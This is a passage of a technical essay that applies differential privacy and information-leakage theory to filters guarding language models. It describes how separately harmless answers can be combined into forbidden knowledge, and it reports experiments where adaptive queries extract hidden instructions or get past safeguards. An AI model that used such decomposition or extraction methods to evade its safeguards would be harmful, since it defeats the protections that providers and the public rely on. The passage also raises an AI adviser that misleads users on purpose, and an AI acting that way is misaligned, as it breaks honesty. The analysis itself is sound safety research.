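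EU institutions are still negotiating how far the law should limit the adversary. The European Commission has proposed a GDPR amendment under which information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, according to the text in the National Law Review. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data in their negotiating position.

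Wu, Xia and He (2017), in *Information Theory of Data Privacy*, tried to preserve a version of Dalenius's goal by similar means. They allow a release to reveal a little about each person, and assume that every adversary starts with at least a certain amount of uncertainty about the data. They argue that this assumption is realistic for large datasets. The Netflix data contained 100,480,507 ratings with at least two possible values each, so complete ignorance of them would amount to more than 100 million bits, and public film reviews covered only a small part of the data. However, total uncertainty is a crude measure of what a reader can do, because someone who knows almost nothing about the ratings may still know the one fact that connects a published figure to a particular person.

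Saeidian and colleagues instead protect only facts that are hard to predict even for someone who knows the statistics of the whole population. By this standard, neither Terry Gross's height nor Bob's higher premium is a breach, because someone who knew the population's averages and disease rates could have reached the same conclusion without the database.

Their guarantee limits the probability of any fact after a release to at most e^ε times its earlier value, or about 2.7 times when ε = 1. If a secret digit has ten equally likely values, the probability of any one value can rise from 10% to at most 27%. But if a secret has only two equally likely values, the limit doesn't prevent a reader from becoming certain of it, since 2.7 × 50% is more than 100%. Saeidian and colleagues prove that a reader who starts with different beliefs cannot become certain of a protected fact either, as long as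 those beliefs rule out nothing that is really possible.

This solution works better for statistics than for dangerous knowledge. In a medical database, the general facts are useful and the facts about individuals are sensitive, but with a poison, a provider may want to withhold the general facts. An expert could predict a correct description of how to make the poison, so a rule that allowed everything an expert could predict would allow that description.

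### What a provider can still promise

Dwork responded to the theorem with differential privacy, which compares the likely output with and without one person's data, rather than what a reader knows before and after a release. If the survey covers 10,000 women, leaving out one who is ten inches shorter than the average changes the average by about a thousandth of an inch, and a little random noise can hide that change. The publisher can promise that taking part in the survey will make almost no difference to what anyone learns, though it still cannot promise that nobody will work out her height.

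The provider of a language model can also make relative promises. It might be able to promise that the thief will learn only what he could have found as easily in an encyclopedia. It cannot promise that he will learn nothing useful, because only a model that told users nothing new could meet that standard, and such a model would also withhold the explanation that helps a farmer recognise poisoning.

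After proving limits on output filters, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, similarly recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary, rather than requiring that a system never produce an output with a certain effect. Their theorems, like Dwork and Naor's, show that failures must exist but not that they are common. A provider can therefore still promise that its model will rarely make a stated group of users much more able to do harm than they would be with a stated alternative, but it has to support that promise with measurements.

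## What differential privacy guarantees instead

Differential privacy expresses the promise to each woman in the height survey as a limit on probabilities. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, considers any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains an additional person. A mechanism A is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

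Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

In words, this means that adding or removing one person makes any set of outputs at most e^ε times as likely as before. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), which cannot be negative. e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. When ε is 10, it is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out very little.

The set S can be all the outputs that would lead to a certain consequence. Dwork gives the example of an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover someone. If S is the set of outputs that would lead the insurer to refuse, the person's presence in the database changes the chance of a refusal by at most a factor of e^ε. This limit holds whatever else the insurer knows, because that knowledge affects only which outputs belong to S.

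Nobody can tell whether a program is differentially private by looking at an output. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that counts the 52-year-old women in a census. The count is 523 with a woman called Jessie and 522 without her. If the program publishes exact counts, someone who knows everyone else's age can work out Jessie's. Now suppose the program adds random noise, with each further step from the true count less likely by a factor of e^ε. It might still publish 523, but that number is now only e^ε times as likely with Jessie as without her. With ε = 1, the published number equals the true count about 46% of the time and is within two of it about 93% of the time.

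A program without randomness can satisfy the definition only if its output is the same whatever the data. An exact count, for example, produces 523 with probability 1 if Jessie is in the data and probability 0 if she is not. It fails the definition because no multiple of 0 is as large as 1.

### A survey with coin tosses

The oldest example of such a mechanism comes from survey research. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, a way to ask embarrassing questions without learning any one person's true answer. In a common version, a researcher asks whether people have a certain disease, and each person does the following in private:

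1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, answer truthfully.
2. If it lands tails, toss it again. Answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

An ill person says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a healthy person with probability 1/4. An ill person is therefore three times as likely as a healthy one to say "yes", and the ratio is reversed for "no". The factor e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

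The researcher can still estimate how common the disease is. If y is the share of people who say "yes", the share who are ill is about 2y − 1/2. Among 10,000 people of whom 10% are ill, about 3,000 will say "yes", and 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 gives the correct 10%. The coin tosses typically shift this estimate by about 0.9 percentage points. With only 100 people, the typical error is about 9 points, which makes the survey nearly useless.

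Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain participant is ill, which is odds of 1 to 9. A "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 9, so the acquaintance should raise the estimate to 25%. A "no" should lower it to about 3.6%. No single answer can move the estimate outside this range.

Several answers together can reveal much more than one. If the participant tosses new coins each time and answers "yes" five times, the acquaintance's odds that the participant is ill are multiplied by 3⁵ = 243. They become 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. This is the worst case, and an ill person has only a 24% chance of producing it. An ill person is more likely to give four "yes" answers and one "no", which would bring the acquaintance's estimate to 75%. Repeating the first answer five times, without new coin tosses, would reveal no more than giving it once.

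### Why the guarantee survives later calculations

K-anonymity failed when readers combined tables or reversed the generalisation. Differential privacy limits what either kind of attack can achieve, and the proofs of this are short.

Differential privacy's guarantee still holds after post-processing, which means any further calculation on the published output. Let f be such a calculation, S any set of its possible results, and T the set of outputs that f turns into a member of S. The result falls in S exactly when the original output falls in T. The definition's limit applies to every set of outputs, including T, so the same limit applies to the result. This is true however sophisticated f is, however much computing power it takes, and even if no one has invented it yet. The publisher can also reveal the program, including the distribution of its noise, without weakening the guarantee. Cohen's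 downcoding attack, by contrast, worked because the reader knew how the program chose what to hide.

If two mechanisms with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ use separate randomness, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing one person changes the first probability by at most a factor of e^ε₁ and the second by at most a factor of e^ε₂, so the product changes by at most a factor of e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The parameters add up under composition, even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. If each of the two hospitals that treated Alice had published its statistics with ε = 0.1, the two releases together would have had ε = 0.2, and neither hospital would have needed to know about the other.

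Publishers therefore treat ε as a *privacy budget*. Each release uses some of it, and when it runs out the publisher must stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. Dwork says this is unavoidable, because overly accurate answers to too many questions always destroy privacy. She describes the goal of research on algorithms as postponing that point for as long as possible.

One way to postpone it is to tolerate a small additional probability, δ (delta):

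Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

It would take an improbable run of bad luck for every answer in a long series to reveal as much as it can. With this allowance, k answers with the parameter ε₀ each have a combined ε of at most

k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1) + ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ)).

A thousand answers, each with ε₀ = 0.01, have a total ε of at most 10 under basic composition, which adds the individual values. Advanced composition gives a tighter bound of about 1.8 when δ is one in a million.

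The allowance δ has to be tiny. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider a program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's complete record. Changing one record alters the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, so the program satisfies the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. They conclude that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n, which is one in a million for 10,000 people and ε = 0.1. The program also shows why the original definition limits the ratio of two probabilities rather than their difference. A person's record has zero probability of being published if it isn't in the data, so even a small chance of publishing it when it is there exceeds any limit on the ratio.

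### What the adversary concludes

The rise from 10% to 25% comes from comparing the acquaintance's beliefs before and after an answer. This comparison works for a single randomised answer, which depends on nobody else's health. It cannot work in general for a study of many people, because Dwork had proved that no useful release keeps every reader's beliefs close to what they were before.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare the adversary's actual posterior with the one the adversary would have reached without one person's data. They prove that if a mechanism is ε-differentially private, the probability of any conclusion under one posterior is at most e^(2ε) times its probability under the other. This holds for every prior, every output and every person. With ε = 0.05, a conclusion that would be 20% likely without someone's data can be at most about 22% likely with it.

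The proof follows from Bayes' rule. The chance that the mechanism produces the observed output appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Replacing one person's data changes the numerator and the denominator each by at most a factor of e^ε, so their quotient changes by at most a factor of e^(2ε). The bound doesn't depend on the prior, so the publisher doesn't have to guess what anyone knows. The semantic version of ℓ-diversity was impractical because it required that guess.

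Kasiviswanathan and Smith also prove a partial converse. When ε is small, any mechanism that keeps the two posteriors close for every adversary is differentially private, with a somewhat larger parameter. The formula about output probabilities is therefore nearly equivalent to a semantic definition whose baseline is the same release without one person's data.

### Harm from the findings

This baseline leaves out a kind of harm that many people would call a loss of privacy. In one of Dwork's examples, Mary, a smoker, pays higher insurance premiums after a study links smoking to cancer, much as Bob did. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so under the definition the study has not breached her privacy. The finding also leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

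Kifer and colleagues argue that an unwanted inference about someone is a breach only if the use of that person's data caused it. They give the example of a large study that linked smoking to cancer and ended in 1972. Anyone who sees a chain smoker born after that year can infer a high risk of lung cancer, but the study cannot have disclosed data about someone who did not yet exist. A rule against such inferences would forbid medical research.

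The argument is less convincing when the "general" finding concerns only a few people. Kasiviswanathan and Smith cite work by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who helped develop ℓ-diversity and who objected that records are often correlated. Suppose five members of a family take part in the coin-toss survey, and the disease is so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. If all five answer "yes", the odds that the father is ill rise 243-fold, so an acquaintance who had put the probability at 10% would now put it at 96%.

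The definition is still satisfied. The other four answers alone would have multiplied the odds by 81 and raised the acquaintance's estimate to 90%, so the father's own answer only raised it to 96%. A defender of the definition can fairly reply that he could not have protected himself by declining to take part. But the acquaintance is now 96% sure that he is ill, which he did not want people to know.

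The researcher could protect the family as a unit by dividing the budget among its members. Each would then answer truthfully only about 55% of the time, and the error in the survey's estimate would be about five times as large. The researcher would also have to know in advance who is connected to whom.

### Choosing epsilon

The definition does not specify how large ε should be. Dwork calls the choice "a social question" and notes that the many databases holding data on the same person over a lifetime complicate it. A publisher who sets ε = 20 can truthfully advertise differential privacy, although the factor e^ε is then almost 500 million.

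Partly in response to claims of this kind, the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. It gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy does not support such an absolute promise, so a buyer needs to know at least the values of ε and δ, what counts as one person's data, and how many releases the privacy budget covers.

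One way to make ε easier to judge is to translate it into probabilities. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, assume an adversary who knows every record except the target's and wants to find out whether the target is in the data. If the adversary's prior probability is p, the posterior is at most

p / ( p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε) ).

| ε | A prior of 10% rises to at most | A prior of 50% rises to at most | Largest possible rise from any prior |
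|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 52% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 23% | 73% | 24 points |
| 1.1 (one randomised answer) | 25% | 75% | 27 points |
| 5.5 (five randomised answers) | 96% | 99.6% | 88 points |

The last column addresses critics' objection that a ratio is the wrong measure of risk. Tripling the odds raises a probability of one in a million to about three in a million, which few people would mind, but it raises a probability of 40% to 67%. Kazan and colleagues prove that differential privacy also limits the absolute rise in probability, to at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1).

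Kazan and colleagues illustrate a strict setting, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, with employees who report whether they feel supported by their manager. The manager sees only noisy totals. If the manager thought there was a 50% chance that an employee had answered "no", the totals will leave that estimate between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%. Such figures are easier to discuss than ε, but someone still has to decide how large a rise in the estimate is acceptable. The assumption about the adversary also matters. Other researchers assume instead that people's records are independent, which Kazan and colleagues consider unreasonable for data on a contagious disease.

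### Text about many people

The definition also requires deciding what counts as one person's data. Kifer and colleagues assume that each person has exactly one record, which is roughly true of a census. But in a collection of emails, one message may mention ten people, and one person may appear in thousands of messages that others wrote.

A publisher could protect each message instead of each person, but the guarantee would then be weaker for anyone who appears in many messages. Removing k messages changes the probability of an output by up to a factor of e^(kε). With a strict ε of 0.01 per message, somebody mentioned in a single message would have excellent protection. But 1,841 Enron emails mentioned Ken Lay, so his combined parameter would be about 18, and the factor about 100 million.

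Protecting people directly would mean finding every passage that concerns each of them, including passages that don't name them. The failures of redaction tools suggest how hard that is. When a language model is trained on such text, a guarantee for each document limits what the model can reveal from any single document, but does little to protect a secret that a hundred people have mentioned.

Differential privacy does even less to stop a model from revealing dangerous technical knowledge. So many textbooks describe how an insecticide affects nerves that removing one from the training data would hardly change the model's answer.

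### The census dispute

The most prominent test of differential privacy has been the 2020 US census. In August 2021, the Census Bureau published the figures that states use to redraw voting districts. According to Kifer and colleagues, these were the first US census figures with formal privacy guarantees.

The noise reduces accuracy mainly for small places, because hiding one person takes as much noise in a village as in a city. In the example of the 52-year-old women, setting ε = 0.1 would produce a typical error of about 14, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 20 almost meaningless. The census used a more elaborate method, but it involved the same trade-off. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges concerns that the noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, but gives no measurements of the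 errors.

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in all statistical products of the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). This rules out differential privacy for these products, because no useful mechanism can be differentially private without randomness. The agencies should instead prefer *coarsening*, such as rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. Coarsening and withholding are essentially generalisation and suppression, the two operations that make a table k-anonymous.

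The ban covers more than the 2020 method. In *An American privacy emergency*, a statement that other leading researchers also signed, Dwork (2026) points out that the ban includes swapping records between areas, which the census had used since 1990, and the noise the bureau has added to its workforce statistics since 2002. The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 figures stand.

Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters of the order consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. They have a point, since anyone can see that a table groups ages by decade, while a noisy count looks exact. But grouping also makes data less accurate, and it does not always protect privacy. Dwork describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any one business, the government publishes only totals that cover two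 businesses.

Suppose the brewery and bottler in North Bend employ 17 people and those in South Bend employ 27. The two breweries employ 32 and the two bottlers 12. The two publicly owned companies (the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler) employ 19. Adding the totals for breweries and publicly owned companies gives 51, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend businesses once. Subtracting South Bend's 27 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees, and the other three figures follow by subtraction.

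Rounding every total to the nearest ten would prevent this particular calculation, and the order allows rounding. So the example shows that grouping alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that every permitted method fails. But the agencies do lose a way to prove how much a set of tables can reveal in combination.

The department says its primary objective is accurate and objective information, while Dwork attributes the order to politics. She cites an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. Federal law already forbids the bureau to publish data that identify a person.

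The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the main source of local statistics between censuses. The one-year estimates appeared on 29 October (Census State Data Centers, 2026), and the Census Bureau (2026) now aims to publish the five-year estimates in January 2027. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the bureau's leaders do not plan to discontinue any products, but the bureau accepts that the permitted methods can reduce detail for small areas and groups. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which will give outsiders a chance to measure how much the change reduces detail and privacy.

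### What a broken definition teaches

Differential privacy changed how researchers respond to failure. Dwork describes cryptography before the 1980s as a cycle of "Propose. Break. Propose again." Someone published a code, someone else broke it, and nothing ensured that the repaired version was better. K-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness followed the same pattern. Each repair dealt with the latest attack, but no one had stated what a reader should be unable to do, whatever else that reader knew.

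Goldwasser, Micali and others ended the cycle in cryptography by first defining what it means to break a system and what the adversary knows and can compute. They could then prove that no such adversary can break a given system. A system with such a proof can still fail in practice, but the failure can show what the definition left out. Dwork's example is an encryption standard that an attacker broke in 1998 by submitting altered messages and observing which ones the receiver accepted as valid. A definition that considers only eavesdroppers does not cover this attacker. Cryptographers could respond with a stricter definition that covers the attacker and prove new systems secure under it.

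Dwork and Rebecca Pottenger have made this case for privacy too, arguing that when a definition is precise, each break is evidence about the definition. The program that publishes a random person's record is evidence against limiting differences instead of ratios. Researchers also tried a version in which the original guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, which sounds more natural than adding δ to the formula. But Kazan and colleagues note that this version is rarely used because its guarantee can fail after post-processing. The example of the contagious family shows that protecting each person's contribution is a different goal from keeping a fact about that person secret. A publisher who needs to keep such facts secret has to state which connections between people to protect against.

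Output filters for language models are mostly still in the older cycle of attack and repair. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon researchers' discovery was a sensible repair, but without a definition that specifies the attacker and the other tools available, success against one technique is little evidence of success against the next.

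## Defining harm as information leaked to an adversary

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues define harm by what a particular adversary comes to believe. The provider of a model first lists the forbidden questions. For each one, it also lists a set A of forbidden answers, which contain knowledge that it does not want people to have. The adversary starts with a prior p(a) for each possible answer a. They then ask the model other questions, and the record h of that exchange leads them to a posterior p(a | h). The *impermissible information leakage* is

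Σ_a p(a | h) · log( p(a | h) / p(a) ),

where the sum runs over the forbidden answers only. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the forbidden question is which year opens the safe, and the thief initially gives the correct year a 10% probability. After asking the model about the treaty, he raises that probability to 90%. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.98 nats.

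A test of each output alone would pass the account of the treaty, because the account contains nothing forbidden. The two methods also disagree when a model prints a dangerous recipe that an adversary already knows by heart, because the output fails the test but leaks nothing to that adversary.

### Why the final belief matters

Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the ratio between the two beliefs by the final belief, so that a leak counts for little if the adversary still doubts the answer. The logarithm alone would be simpler, but it would treat a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as equally bad, since both are ninefold.

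| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 5% | −0.69 | −0.03 |

The fourth row could describe an expert who only wants confirmation. In the last row, the model has made the adversary less confident of the forbidden answer, so the leakage is negative.

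The weighting works less well when an adversary can easily test guesses. Suppose a lock has 900 possible codes and the model's answer rules out 800 of them. The thief's belief in the right code rises from 0.11% to 1%, which counts as only 0.02 nats. But if the lock allows ten attempts, his chance of opening it has risen from about 1% to 10%. The provider could avoid this by listing all 900 codes as forbidden answers. The 100 remaining codes would then each contribute 0.022 nats, for a total of 2.2, so the result depends heavily on how the provider writes its list.

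### Why only forbidden answers count

*Mutual information*, the standard measure of how much an output reveals, averages the same kind of sum over all possible answers, both forbidden and permitted. Glukhov and colleagues leave out the permitted answers because a provider has no reason to stop people from learning them.

Suppose a burglar wants to know where a collector keeps a diamond. The model's provider forbids revealing that it is at her home, but allows revealing that it is in a bank vault or a museum. The burglar initially assigns a probability of 10% to the home and 45% each to the bank and the museum. If the model convinces him that the diamond is in the museum, a measure that counted every answer would record 0.8 nats of leakage, but the impermissible leakage is zero. Glukhov and colleagues call such a result "perfectly acceptable".

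When the true answer is the forbidden one, all the permitted answers are false, so a model that convinces a poisoner of something false has leaked nothing by this measure. The measure also doesn't count the harm if the same false answer misleads a farmer. A provider would need a separate rule requiring the model to be honest. Mattsson and colleagues raise a similar possibility, in which an AI adviser misleads both attackers and defenders because this helps the defenders in the long run.

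### Limiting leakage over many answers

A language model's answers are partly random, so a provider cannot know in advance exactly what an adversary will learn. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit the *expected* leakage, which is the average over all the answers that the model might give to k questions:

Σ_h Pr[h] · Σ_a p(a | h) · log( p(a | h) / p(a) ).

They call a filter a *(k, ε)-information censorship mechanism* if this average is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every prior in a stated collection. As in differential privacy, a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

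Nobody can check every combination of k questions, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. The filter also cannot rely on remembering earlier questions, since a user can start a new conversation. Glukhov and colleagues therefore try to derive the limit for k answers from a limit on each one. According to their composition theorem, if a single answer leaks at most ε, then k answers together leak at most

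kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k.

The term D_j measures how much the j-th answer depends on the earlier ones, from the point of view of someone who already knows the answer to the forbidden question.

The example of two random digits that reveal a secret digit x only in combination shows why these extra terms are necessary. Each digit alone leaks nothing, so the provider can set ε arbitrarily close to zero. But for someone who knows x, the first digit determines the second, so D₂ is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the amount of information the two digits reveal together.

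The provider must know the dependence terms to use the theorem, which brings back the problem of examining combinations. Glukhov and colleagues observe that the terms are zero if the truth about the forbidden question fully determines each answer, or if the answers are independent once that truth is known. They conclude that the leakage from each answer then simply adds up.

However, the diamond provides a counterexample. Suppose the model answers two questions about it with "yes" or "no". If the diamond is in the bank, both answers are "no", and if it is in the museum, both are "yes". If it is at home, the model tosses a separate coin for each answer. After one answer, the burglar still puts the chance that it is at home at 10%, so a single answer leaks nothing. The answers are also independent for anyone who knows where the diamond is, so D₂ is zero and the theorem allows no leakage. But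 the burglar can receive one "yes" and one "no" only if the diamond is at home. This combination occurs 5% of the time, and the expected leakage is 0.083 nats.

The last step of the proof is wrong because it sums over every possible answer, although the measure covers only the forbidden ones. A provider can repair the bound by limiting ordinary mutual information, which does add up under these conditions and is never smaller than the expected impermissible leakage. But the provider would also have to restrict what people learn about the bank and the museum.

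### A filter that answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a filter that meets the limit for single answers. It adapts randomised response, the survey method with coin tosses. With probability t, the filter passes on the model's answer, and otherwise it returns a safe string, such as a blank. If the worst single answer would leak L nats, the filter keeps the expected leakage per answer below ε by setting

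t = ε / L,

or t = 1 if ε is larger than L. The blank reveals nothing, because whether it appears is a matter of chance and does not depend on what the model would have answered.

Suppose a single answer can leak 1 nat and the provider wants 20 answers to leak at most 1 nat in total. If leakage adds up, each answer may leak 0.05 nats, so t is 5% and the filter withholds 95% of the answers, including those to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a blank is worthless to an honest user, the model's expected value to that user also falls to a fraction t of what it was.

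The provider could use the filter only for questions that might contribute to a forbidden answer, but it would first have to recognise them. This is hard because each question looks harmless on its own, even when the combined answers are dangerous.

Even with this severe filter, most determined adversaries in the example get the answer. Someone who asks the same question 20 times, with a new random draw each time, has a 64% chance of receiving it at least once. The guarantee still holds, because a 64% chance of learning 1 nat is an expected leakage of 0.64 nats.

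Mattsson and colleagues consider a related idea, in which an AI deliberately gives imperfect or partly random advice. They expect commercial competition to discourage this, since developers want their models to be as useful as possible. They also suggest that a model that holds back too much could be manipulating its users, unless it holds back only with adversaries.

### What honest users lose

Another theorem covers every filter that meets the limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It assumes that an honest user also wants to learn the answer to some question, and measures the benefit by mutual information. Whatever the filter, the benefit from an answer cannot exceed the sum of three amounts:

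- the permitted leakage, ε
- how uncertain the honest user would still be about their own question if they knew the answer to the forbidden one
- how much the adversary learns about permitted answers

This holds for every forbidden question and every prior the provider has listed, so the most restrictive combination sets the limit. Adding to the list can tighten the limit but never loosen it.

A filter can let an honest user learn a lot only if that knowledge differs from the forbidden knowledge, or if it leads adversaries towards permitted conclusions. Suppose a farmer and a poisoner both want to know how an insecticide affects the body, and the provider forbids every answer that explains this. The second and third amounts are then zero, and the farmer can learn no more than ε. If the farmer instead asks for the address of the nearest hospital, knowing about the insecticide would not help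 answer that question, so the theorem allows a full answer.

Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which information is equally useful to both sides. A treasure is in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each choose one to search. Without advice, each gets half of the treasure on average. If an AI reveals the place only to the defender, her average share rises to three quarters, but if both can read the advice, each again gets half on average. An AI that could tell the defender from the attacker would avoid this. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users or asking them follow-up questions that a genuine defender could answer easily, but warn that an attacker may find it worthwhile to imitate one.

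The theorem does not show how often honest and dangerous questions coincide in practice. *OpenSafeIntent* provides some evidence, because it tested models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of the same tasks. Answers counted as helpful only if they were safe, and helpfulness averaged 0.48 on the dual-use versions. Most of the loss came from unsafe answers. When a model's answers were safe throughout, they were only 0.04 less helpful on dual-use versions than on harmless ones. This suggests a model can often be both safe and useful, but the graders judged each answer separately, so they would have missed any information leaked by combining answers.

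### Averages that hide rare disclosures

Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage limit, like differential privacy, still holds after post-processing, so no later calculation on the answers can raise the expected leakage. But the limit applies only to average leakage, whereas differential privacy limits how much any output can reveal.

Suppose a secret code has 1,000 equally likely values, and all of them are forbidden answers. A model reveals the code in 1% of conversations and nothing in the rest. The expected leakage is 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07 nats, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1 nats. Yet if 10,000 adversaries each have one conversation with the model, about 100 will learn the code.

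This model would violate a strict limit on the ratio of probabilities, as in differential privacy, because it prints a particular code 1% of the time if that code is correct and never otherwise. It would pass only with an allowance δ of at least 1%. For the same reason, the random filter fails the strict limit if it has any chance of passing on an answer that reveals the code.

An average can even rank two systems in the wrong order, as in an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith that Issa, Wagner and Kamath discuss in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018). The secret is a random 64-bit string. One system reveals the whole string an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the other always reveals only the first 9 bits.

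| | Reveals everything an eighth of the time | Always reveals 9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret | at least 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Maximal leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The first system looks slightly safer when measured by mutual information. Expected impermissible leakage gives the same figures, and so the same wrong ranking, because every possible secret would be a forbidden answer here.

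*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information suits a communication channel used many times, but not an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes a different measure, *min-entropy*, which models an adversary who gets a single guess at the secret.

Issa and colleagues propose another measure based on guessing, *maximal leakage*, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any fact that depends on the secret. In the example with 1,000 codes, the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, a factor of 11, so the maximal leakage is 2.4 nats, far above the average of 0.07. Issa and colleagues intended the measure for cases where the designer does not know which fact the adversary wants, so it needs no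 list of forbidden answers.

Maximal leakage still averages over outputs, and Issa and colleagues assume that the designer tolerates a disclosure if it is unlikely enough. They show that taking the worst case over outputs and priors instead leads to *local differential privacy*, the kind of guarantee that randomised response gives each participant. A provider could adopt this stricter standard, but its model could then never clearly answer a question that bears on the secret.

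### Which adversaries and which answers

Unlike differential privacy, a leakage limit holds only for the priors that the provider has stated. The provider cannot simply include every possible prior, because if those priors included, for each useful answer, that of a reader like the one in Dwork and Naor's proof, the filter would have to withhold nearly everything.

Less contrived priors also affect the result. Fully revealing a code leaks 6.9 nats if it has 1,000 equally likely values and 13.8 nats if it has a million. A provider that extends its guarantee from the first case to the second has to halve t, so the person who knows least determines how often everyone else gets an answer.

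The provider also needs a list of forbidden questions and answers, whereas the publisher of a differentially private table does not have to decide which facts are sensitive. Experts could write such a list for known weapons, but the list would itself be dangerous and would omit new kinds of attack.

An adversary's beliefs are easier to measure when the adversary is a program rather than a person. Glukhov and colleagues used a weaker model as the adversary and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Individually harmless answers raised its confidence in the right answer. This test is semantic, unlike a count of forbidden texts, because it compares the weaker model's confidence before and after it received those answers. But the baseline was the weaker model without a search engine, so the experiment does not show whether the answers added anything to what is easily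 available elsewhere.

Confidence in the right option is also different from the ability to do harm. The weaker model only had to choose among a few options, while a real adversary would have to know what to ask for and then act on the answer. Experts had not considered the dataset's questions and answers explicitly dangerous. Controlled trials test ability more directly by comparing what people can do with and without a model.

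The mathematics also leaves out the help that language models often give by doing calculations. It assumes that the adversary updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and so draws every conclusion that the available facts support. Such an adversary would learn nothing from a model that carried out a long calculation on public data, but a real attacker might need that calculation. Mattsson and colleagues' main theorem does cover this case, because it concerns players with limited computing power. In an experiment, a program's confidence can rise because a model has done such a calculation for it, but the leakage theorems do not cover programs that reason imperfectly.

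### Leakage in later research

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, ask how many questions an attacker needs if each answer reveals only a little. They use ordinary mutual information, and one of their results concerns a secret with K equally likely values. Let I be the number of bits that each answer reveals about the secret, and assume that the answers are independent for someone who knows it. An attacker who wants to be wrong at most a share e of the time needs at least

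( (1 − e) · log₂ K − 1 ) / I

questions. For a code with 1,000 values, an error rate of 1% and a leak of 0.1 bits per answer, this is 89 questions. If each answer leaked twice as much, it would be 45. A provider that knew I could therefore choose a limit on the number of questions.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula, log₂(1/e) / I, which they incorrectly present as a lower bound on the number of questions needed for every kind of secret. If a single answer fully reveals a yes-or-no secret, one question is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error rate of 1%.

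Their experiments still support the general relationship. Across seven models, attackers who adapted their queries needed about half as many when the measured leak per answer doubled. They needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, but a few dozen when they also saw its full reasoning. These attacks aimed to obtain hidden instructions, recover deleted texts or get past safeguards. In the tests of safeguards, an attack succeeded when a classifier flagged the output as harmful. The researchers therefore used the mathematics of leakage to study how quickly a content rule fails, and did not measure how much dangerous knowledge anyone gained.

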